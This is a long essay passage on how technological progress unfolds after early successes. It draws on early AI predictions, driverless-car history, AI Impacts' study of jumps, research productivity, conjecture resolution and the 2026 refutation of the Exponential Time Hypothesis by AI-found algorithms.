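Both programs needed a person to state the problem exactly, with a starting point, a goal and a list of permitted steps. Putting an everyday problem into that form often takes most of the effort of solving it.

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. He added that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

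Dreyfus checked these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before they were due. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Even the Logic Theorist's success was weak evidence for the value of heuristics, because a program by Hao Wang had since proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without them. The larger difficulty was the combinatorial explosion, which the Lighthill report blamed in 1973 for much of the field's disappointment.

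A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and AI systems have proved important theorems in the 2020s. There is no agreed test for the prediction about music, and most psychologists still do not write their theories as programs. Language models, which can be given problems in ordinary words, have come closest to the general ability that Simon expected. They are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that by 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on neural networks.

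### Driverless cars

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and no vehicle got further than about seven miles. In a second race eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles completed a 60-mile race through the streets of a closed air base while obeying California traffic rules and driving among other moving cars.

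The desert course had no traffic, and DARPA gave the teams the route shortly before the start as a list of coordinates with speed limits. The 2007 race added traffic but had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

Google hired several leading engineers from these races in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2015 the project's director, Chris Urmson, said the team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence at sixteen. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

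Two accidents show difficulties that these forecasts had underestimated. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a dark road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict where she was going. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped, but its software was programmed to pull over after a collision, so it then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the side of the road. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

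Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and was aiming for a million by the end of the year. Baidu had reported 250,000 a week, mostly in China, in late 2025. Driverless taxis are therefore a real business in late 2026, but they still work only in areas their operators have prepared. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, about as far as all Americans drive in 20 minutes.

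### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel had a general explanation for delays like these. As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) summarises it, going from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually much easier than going from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a machine do something badly for the first time assume that more development will perfect it, an assumption Bar-Hillel called the fallacy of the first step.

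Bar-Hillel had already given a numerical example in 1960. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, because many of its words have more than one English equivalent. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the renderings, but it may have done much less than 99% of the work, because the remaining four words may be the hard ones. Bar-Hillel compared this to what others had called the "80% fallacy": the last 20% of a job can take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent may be impossible.

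Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued more broadly that AI as a whole had a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. This goes further than the 80% fallacy, because Bar-Hillel's last 20% might only take a great deal of effort, while no amount of effort would let someone reach the moon by climbing trees.

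Not all of Dreyfus's evidence fit the pattern he claimed. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, but conceded that pattern recognition had had no simple early successes. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had also kept improving until it beat a former Connecticut champion. Chauvet later extended the pattern into a cycle of success, criticism and difficulty that repeats every 30 years, with a third round of criticism starting around 2018. That round has not led to stagnation so far, and the neural networks that critics were discussing then have since improved greatly.

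A long delay doesn't always follow a first success. AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 image-recognition contest was about 16%. Three years later, the winner's error rate was below 4%, lower than the error rate of about 5% for a person who had trained on the same task.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered Dreyfus in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). His main objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm could work. He also objected that Dreyfus relied on early papers and announced "stagnation" without saying how he measured progress. Papert argued that as a field matures, research naturally moves from building whole systems to solving technical problems, and that outsiders can mistake this for a halt. A metallurgist,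 for example, may do important work in aviation without being able to build an aeroplane.

Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring numbers. Dreyfus had treated checkers as a game that computers could calculate, unlike chess. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. The difference is big, but it is one of degree, and Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

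Both sides could claim some support from a chess program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 Greenblatt's program beat him. Forbes reports that Bar-Hillel then played it too. Its good textbook moves made it look better than it was, until Bar-Hillel deliberately chose an inferior tenth move. The program took a minute and a half to reply and made a terrible mistake.

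Papert was right on the logical point. The rules of 1954 could not be developed into a good translation system, but that did not make good translation impossible. He was also right that it was unsafe to generalise from the small computers of the time. Training Google's 2016 translation network took about 10²⁰ operations for a single language pair. The IBM 701 used in the Georgetown demonstration could do about 2,000 multiplications a second, so the same training would have taken it more than a billion years. However, more computing power would not have improved the older programs' translations. The Georgetown rules, for example, would run faster on a modern computer but produce the same output.

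Papert later made a similar mistake himself. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, which proved that neural networks with a single layer have severe limits. Their intuitive judgment, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, was that extending these networks to many layers would be "sterile", but today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

The first-step fallacy is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from a demonstration. It does not show that the goal is impossible, because it applies only to the approach people have tried. It also does not indicate how long it will take to find another approach, which took several decades for machine translation.

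Driverless cars fit the tree-climbing comparison less well, because progress was slow even though engineers kept roughly the same approach. Waymo's cars still use laser sensors and detailed maps, as the best vehicles in 2007 did, although neural networks now make up much of the software.

### Why the last part can take the longest

One reason is that a short demonstration provides little evidence about rare failures. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A perfect run of *n* trials is therefore good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

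Getting 60 sentences right shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in 20, and even this assumes the sentences were picked at random. Stanley's 132 miles show only that its failure rate was below about one every 44 miles. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to go about 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it was at least as safe. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner. Waymo's own analysis of its first 127 million miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

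Rare situations also take a long time to find. Suppose a car meets one kind of unusual situation every 1,000 miles, another every 10,000, another every 100,000 and so on, and that engineers can fix each kind only after they have seen it. Once they have fixed the first, the car will fail about every 9,000 miles. Getting to one failure every 90,000 miles takes about ten times as much driving, and the next step takes ten times as much again. If there are also more kinds of rare situation than common ones, each step gains less. Simulation and larger fleets let engineers collect the extra miles faster. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is optimistic by comparison.

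How much this matters depends on how reliable the system has to be. Someone reading a foreign website can put up with a garbled sentence, so millions of people used online translation long before it was good. Translating a contract requires more accuracy. If a system gets 95% of sentences right and its errors are independent, a 100-sentence contract has a 0.6% chance of being free of errors. Raising that chance to 95% requires cutting the error rate to about one sentence in 2,000, a hundredfold improvement.

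People can correct a machine's mistakes in the meantime, as Bar-Hillel recommended for translation. But he warned against systems that produce smooth text and are right about 95% of the time, because readers would have few clues that anything was wrong. People supervising automated cars can also miss mistakes. Uber's car had a safety operator behind the wheel in 2018, but according to police she was streaming a television show on a phone shortly before the crash. Several years earlier, Google had lent partly automated cars to employees and filmed some of them using their phones on the motorway and one asleep. It then abandoned partial automation and decided to wait until its cars needed no driver, which left it with no product to sell during the years of remaining work.

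## Surveys across many technologies and research fields

A better guide than a few famous projects would be a large set of technologies, each with a record long enough to show whether progress sped up. AI Impacts came close to assembling one in its study of jumps. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, some by offering a bounty, and found enough data to examine 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. (Grace's summary gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38.)

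### How a jump becomes a number of years

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, shows how the study converts a jump into years of earlier progress:

1. The fastest ocean liners averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and 26 knots in 1909, so the record had risen by about 0.22 knots a year.
2. John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 knots in a converted bomber, 80 knots more than the best liner.
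3. At the old rate, a gain of 80 knots would have taken about 361 years.
4. Almost ten years had passed since the 1909 record, which leaves a jump of 351 years.

This calculation assumes that the liners' speed grew linearly. If it had grown exponentially, by about 1.3% a year, the same flight would have been only about 100 years ahead.

A jump of more than a century can also come from a trend that hardly deserves the name. The tallest structure in the world grew by about nine metres between 1311 and 1884, so the Eiffel Tower, at 300 metres, comes out more than 9,000 years early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore adds a second test. A jump is *robust* if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear and that the new result falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. The Eiffel Tower fails this test. Ten events passed it and were worth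 more than a century each:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
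| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of any object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

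The size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. The Paris Gun could throw a shell 25 miles up but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Penicillin, by contrast, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump of more than a century. Grace wonders whether jumps are rarer where people are already working hard on what is being measured. Computer chess fits that idea, since its ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the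 trend stands out.

### A jump is often the start of a faster trend

For anyone asking what follows an early success, the most useful finding concerns the years after a jump. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Some of the changes were very large:

| Measure | Turning point | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
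| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press, 15th century | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flash, 1943 | 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-powered cars, 1960s | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and in 14 of them the rate of progress changed along with a jump. The share of individual jumps that came with a rate change must be lower, because those 20 trends had 88 jumps in total.

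The method also creates part of the link between jumps and faster progress. When a trend steepens, the first results on the new slope count as jumps because they lie far above the old trend line, and AI Impacts usually waits for the third point of a faster phase before it measures against the new rate.

Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, and after the *Great Eastern*, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Periods of fast progress also end. The official airspeed record has stood since 1976 and the land speed record since 1997.

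### Superconductors: a burst and then a plateau

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists measure this temperature in kelvins (K), which start at absolute zero. Room temperature is a little under 300 K. The first known superconductor, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and works below 4.2 K. By 1973 the record had risen only to 23 K, and most physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out anything much above 30 K.

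In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen instead of the usual metal alloys, and found one that superconducted at 35 K. This raised the record by only 12 K, but it was a proof of principle, and other laboratories now knew where to look. Within a year a related ceramic, YBCO, had reached 93 K, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen, and by 1988 the record was about 125 K.

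AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the change of pace at 0.41 K a year before YBCO and 5.7 K a year afterwards. The second figure depends on what counts as a record. It is close to the slope of a line from 35 K in 1986 to 203 K in 2015, and the 2015 material, a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, superconducts at that temperature only under about 1.5 million atmospheres. The records look very different at ordinary pressure:

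| Year | Record at ordinary pressure | Record under high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 35 K | – |
| 1988 | 125 K | – |
| 1993 | 133 K | 164 K |
| 2015 | 133 K | 203 K |
| 2025 | 133 K | 298 K |
| 2026 | 151 K | 298 K |

*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) reports superconductivity at 298 K in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. Physicists had wanted a room-temperature superconductor for decades, but the high pressure this one needs makes it impractical for power lines.

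The record superconducting transition temperature at ordinary pressure did not change for 33 years. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) describes how a team at the University of Houston broke it by squeezing a known ceramic, cooling it to 4.2 K and then suddenly releasing the pressure. The samples were less than a tenth of a millimetre across, and warming them above 200 K degraded the effect. Even counting this result, the record has risen by an average of 0.55 K a year since 1993, close to the pace before Bednorz and Müller's 1986 discovery. Their discovery did accelerate progress, but the acceleration lasted about seven years for the ordinary-pressure record, the measure that matters most to engineers.

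### Transatlantic flight: steady gains behind a threshold

The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 for a different reason. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner. Engineers gradually increased the speed and range of aeroplanes over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly well over a thousand miles without landing. By then it was four times as fast as a ship. Grace estimates that if the Wrights' machine had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

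The jump in Atlantic crossings could have been predicted from the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not from the record of earlier crossings. The same was true of the intercontinental missile, which has to travel extremely fast to cover the distance. Driverless taxis have a similar threshold. Engineers spent years making the cars more reliable while the number of paid rides without a driver stayed at zero.

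From 1919 to 1974, the record speed for a transatlantic crossing rose by about 27 knots a year, some 120 times the rate in the age of liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* lists later records from 174 knots in 1938 to 1,569 knots in 1974, set by an American SR-71 spy plane. Nobody has crossed faster since, and airline passengers have crossed at about half Concorde's speed since it retired in 2003.

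### Why these figures are upper bounds

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. The researchers picked trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so AI Impacts treats this figure as at most an upper bound for technology in general. The ten events are also not independent, since four of them involve speeds across the same ocean.

The records are uncertain too. AI Impacts did not verify its data on Atlantic crossings, and it relied on one researcher's opinion to decide which jumps were robust. Grace expected many small errors but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the large robust events.

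A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that nobody before the atomic bomb would have thought to forecast the power of explosives by plotting it, so the trend line was chosen in hindsight. This objection is fair for the bomb but less so for Atlantic crossings, because shipping companies had competed for the speed record for decades before 1919.

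### Research that gets harder as it advances

AI Impacts looked at results and mostly left out the effort behind them. Four economists did the opposite. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Effort here means research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an "effective" number of researchers. Research productivity is the percentage growth that each of them produces. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially indefinitely.

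Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or about 35% growth a year. Keeping that up took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace.

| Field | Change in research productivity |
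|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | about −5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about −5% a year |
| American firms, average | about −10% a year |
| The American economy since the 1930s | −5.1% a year |

Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. It also fell at more than 85% of the firms in the sample.

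Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title than "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Chip density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If 18 times as many researchers were adding three million times as many transistors per chip each year, each researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many as before. Over this period, the number of transistors added per chip each year rose enormously, while density kept doubling at a steady rate and doublings per researcher fell steeply.

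The equation also implies that progress accelerates on a logarithmic scale only if research effort grows faster than research productivity falls. In chips, the two have roughly cancelled out. An early success can make effort grow fast enough by attracting money and people, as seems to have happened with superconductors after 1986. Effort could also grow fast enough if AI systems supplied much of it themselves.

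### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, rather than the figures behind it. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending rose on average. Firms that patented more also grew more, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents did not account for declined.

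Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* draws on an earlier version of this work. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% since 1977, but the data were too noisy to be sure it had risen at all. Later patents might have been more trivial, so the researchers also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per dollar as in 1977. The article attributes the slowdown to markets, because less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. In its hypothetical example, plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers do not buy them, so yields stagnate even though research is going well.

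This is a good objection to using economic growth or farm yields as a measure of ideas, but it is much weaker for chips, where density is a technical measurement of the product itself and the best designs sold in enormous numbers. The amount of invention behind each patent also varies. After American law made patents easier to enforce from the 1980s, chip makers filed many more, partly for use in licensing disputes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, and they do not rise and fall together. The decline is therefore well established for percentage gains in particular technologies, but unsettled for ideas in general.

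### How long conjectures stayed open

Progress is easier to measure in mathematics, because a conjecture is either settled or open. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled. The calculation includes conjectures that were still open, since leaving them out would overstate the speed of progress. The share still open fell exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures would still be open 117 years after they were proposed, and a quarter after 234.

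On such a curve, the chance of a solution is the same every year, here about 0.6%, or 6% per decade, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is no more likely to be solved next year than a new one. This is some evidence against the idea that partial results steadily bring a solution closer. But easier conjectures tend to be solved first, which would lower the yearly chance over time and could hide a real benefit from accumulated work.

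The sample has biases. People may remember old conjectures mainly because somebody solved them, which makes solutions look quicker, while very hard problems become famous for being hard, which makes solutions look slower. Bergal also had few conjectures with very long histories. The list dates from 2014 and was updated in 2020, before AI systems began to settle open conjectures, so its rate of about 6% per decade is the baseline for judging their pace.

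### What base rate follows

These studies support the claim that progress will continue as long as people keep increasing their effort. Chip density and crop yields grew steadily for decades as effort increased. But a record can also stand for a generation, as happened with superconductors and airspeed.

The starting odds that the rate of progress will rise are low. A trend in the AI Impacts study had a large robust jump in about 0.1% of years on average, or roughly 1% per decade, and smaller jumps were more common. The odds are much higher after a first jump, though 14 in 20 is too high for the reasons above. By a stricter standard, only four of the 16 trends that had a robust jump of more than ten years' progress had a second.

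Jumps are also a narrower category than milestones. The Wright brothers' 1903 flight was a proof of principle, but it did not affect the Atlantic record for sixteen years. Many other first successes led to nothing and were never included in any dataset. Neither survey measured the odds after a typical milestone, but they are therefore probably well below the odds after a jump.

The surveys provide almost no evidence about whether faster hardware alone will be enough. Most of the trends involved no computing, and chip-making, the one field that tracked hardware closely, needed more and more researchers to produce faster hardware.

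## What complexity theory says about faster machines

Around 1960 many researchers had high hopes for programs that prove theorems by working mechanically through the consequences of a set of axioms. By 1973, according to Lighthill and colleagues, the people closest to this work thought that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled any advantage from more powerful computers. Only heuristic methods had made progress. Lighthill counted this as a setback for AI because, by "heuristic", he meant methods that relied on knowledge people had gained by solving the same kind of problem and had then put into the program.

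John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they normally used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving. He also reported that, in experiments, chess programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged a position they did examine.

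### How much further a faster machine can look

Suppose every position offers b choices and a program looks d levels ahead. It has to examine about b^d sequences. A machine that can examine N sequences in the time available therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

A machine s times faster examines sN sequences, so it reaches

log(sN) / log b = d + log s / log b

If a program searches every branch of a tree with b choices at each position, a machine s times faster can search log s / log b levels deeper in the same time, regardless of the original depth. A common estimate for chess is 35 legal moves in an average position (Papert used 30), so a thousandfold speedup adds 1.9 levels, or about one more move by each player. For a program that tries all 2^n settings of n switches, the same speedup adds about ten switches.

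Exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in search depth. If computing power doubles every two years, a brute-force chess program can search one level deeper about every ten years, for as long as the doubling lasts. "Cancelled" is therefore a little too strong a word for what the combinatorial explosion does to hardware gains. Whether linear growth is disappointing depends on how much one more level is worth.

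McCarthy's heuristics change b, the number of moves considered at each position. If a heuristic reduces b from 35 to 6, the same machine can look about twice as far ahead. Faster hardware also becomes more useful, since a thousandfold speedup now adds 3.9 levels instead of 1.9. Because hardware and methods each make improvements in the other more effective, it is hard to determine how much each contributed to a result.

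All of this assumes that the program has to search an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, try to establish when that is true.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps on an input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. Faster machines help a lot with these problems. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, however large they already were.

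*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of those switches is in its named position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 to be off or switch 7 to be on. The problem is to decide whether any setting obeys all the rules. Checking one setting takes a single pass through the list, but there are 2^n settings.

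In the early 1970s Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp showed that 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in NP into it. One of those problems is whether a sliding-tile puzzle has a solution within a given number of moves. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

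These statements concern the *worst case*, meaning the input of each size on which an algorithm takes longest. Even in the worst case, some algorithms are much faster than trying every setting. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record as about 1.307^n steps as of August 2026. For 100 switches that is roughly 400 billion steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every setting. The record was still exponential, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only 26 more switches in the same time. It had improved little since 1999, when Uwe Schöning reached 1.334^n.

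### The hypothesis and its refutation

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which states that, for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. Better methods might lower the constant in the exponent, but not below δ. If ETH is true, Lighthill's pessimism holds permanently for this problem. The largest puzzle that a machine can be sure of solving will grow only in proportion to the logarithm of its speed, whatever methods people invent.

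ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that breaks it. Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which also settles whether there are any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O allows for a constant factor that does not depend on n. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows and so eventually falls below any fixed δ. The running time is therefore barely subexponential. If the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of switches, the bound improves slightly to 2^(O(n/√log n)). The saving, √log n, then doubles only when n is raised to its fourth power, for example from a million switches to 10^24.

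Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods without advanced mathematics. If 100 switches form two groups of 50 and no rule involves switches from both groups, a program can count the settings that satisfy the rules in each group separately and multiply the results. That takes 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split this way because their rules connect all the switches. To get around this, OpenAI's algorithm constructs a family of related puzzles, one for each value of a number T. T = 0 gives the original puzzle, and certain other values give puzzles that nearly split.

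Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3":

1. Score each rule 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiply the two scores, and add up the products over all eight settings. The total is 5, the number of settings that obey both rules.
2. In the second rule only, replace switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. The total is now 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
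4. The total changes along a straight line with slope −2. A line with that slope and a height of 3 at T = 1 has a height of 5 at T = 0.

The program can therefore recover the answer to the tangled puzzle from the version that splits. In a large puzzle the line becomes a complicated curve, so the algorithm needs several values of T and many rates of change at each. The teams also never separate completely, so the algorithm has to try every combination of a few summary figures, such as how many switches are on in each team. Most of the ingenuity goes into keeping the computation for all of these well below 2^n steps at the same time.

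Anthropic's algorithm works on a network in which every pair of K nodes shares a string of bits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how the algorithm rewrites the tests of whether the two ends of a link agree as a sum of simpler terms, merges groups of nodes, and repeats this on the merged network. Each extra round squares the number of nodes, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent by about √2. The saving is so small because it grows as the square root of log K.

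### Why nobody will run these algorithms

OpenAI's paper does not state the constant hidden by the big-O notation in its general bound. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the bound would beat brute force only for puzzles with more than about 10^126 switches. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. They also worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's sharper bound and found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement on brute force only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

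Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier algorithms instead of with brute force. When there are as many rules as switches, Anthropic's algorithm originally needed about 2^33,858 rules to beat them, and Majdoddin's improvements reduced this to about 2^420, or around 10^126. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Further tuning won't fix this, because Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches.

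The refutation is a proof of principle, and Majdoddin's bound is good evidence that the same approach does not lead to a practical solver, though a different one might. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings. Impagliazzo expected that it would have immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field.

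The episode also shows that slow past progress is weak evidence about what is possible. There was no true exponential limit, although twenty-seven years of work had lowered the base only from 1.334 to 1.307 and seemed to be slowly converging on one. Even so, practical 3-SAT solving did not get much faster in October 2026.

A much larger saving, such as a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, would make faster hardware far more useful. Nobody has such an algorithm for 3-SAT, and the proved bound is far worse. The table gives the largest n that each running time allows within a fixed budget. At a billion steps a second, 2^40 steps take about 18 minutes and 2^50 take 13 days.

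| Steps needed | n with 2^40 steps | n with 2^50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 | 50 |
| 1.307^n | 103 | 129 |
| 2^√n (illustration) | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| n³ | about 10,300 | about 104,000 |

The budget grows about a thousandfold in every row. The extra speed adds 10 to n when the running time is 2^n, adds 900 when it is 2^√n, and multiplies n by ten when it is n³. So the effect of faster machines on a hard problem depends mainly on how the best available algorithm's running time grows with n, which buying hardware does not change.

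### Which hardness results lost their support

Hundreds of published results relied on ETH. A typical proof translates 3-SAT into another problem, then argues that a fast algorithm for that problem would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. Now that ETH is false, these arguments no longer rule out such an algorithm.

Brunner and colleagues found that many of these results need only a small repair. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed a weaker assumption, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems with inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. This rules out 2^(L^0.99) steps, for example. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis because n/√log n eventually outgrows n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues proved that the old translations still work under it with a slightly smaller exponent. For instance,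 theorists used ETH to rule out algorithms much faster than 2^√n for finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. They can now use the Satisfiability Hypothesis to rule out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.49) steps.

Without ETH, researchers can no longer show that some problems need about 2^(n log n) steps and others only about 2^n, because the older hypothesis is too coarse. Some results about approximate solutions also lost their basis. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) describes many questions about the best possible algorithm as open again, and notes that theorists disagree on whether the weaker hypothesis is reasonable.

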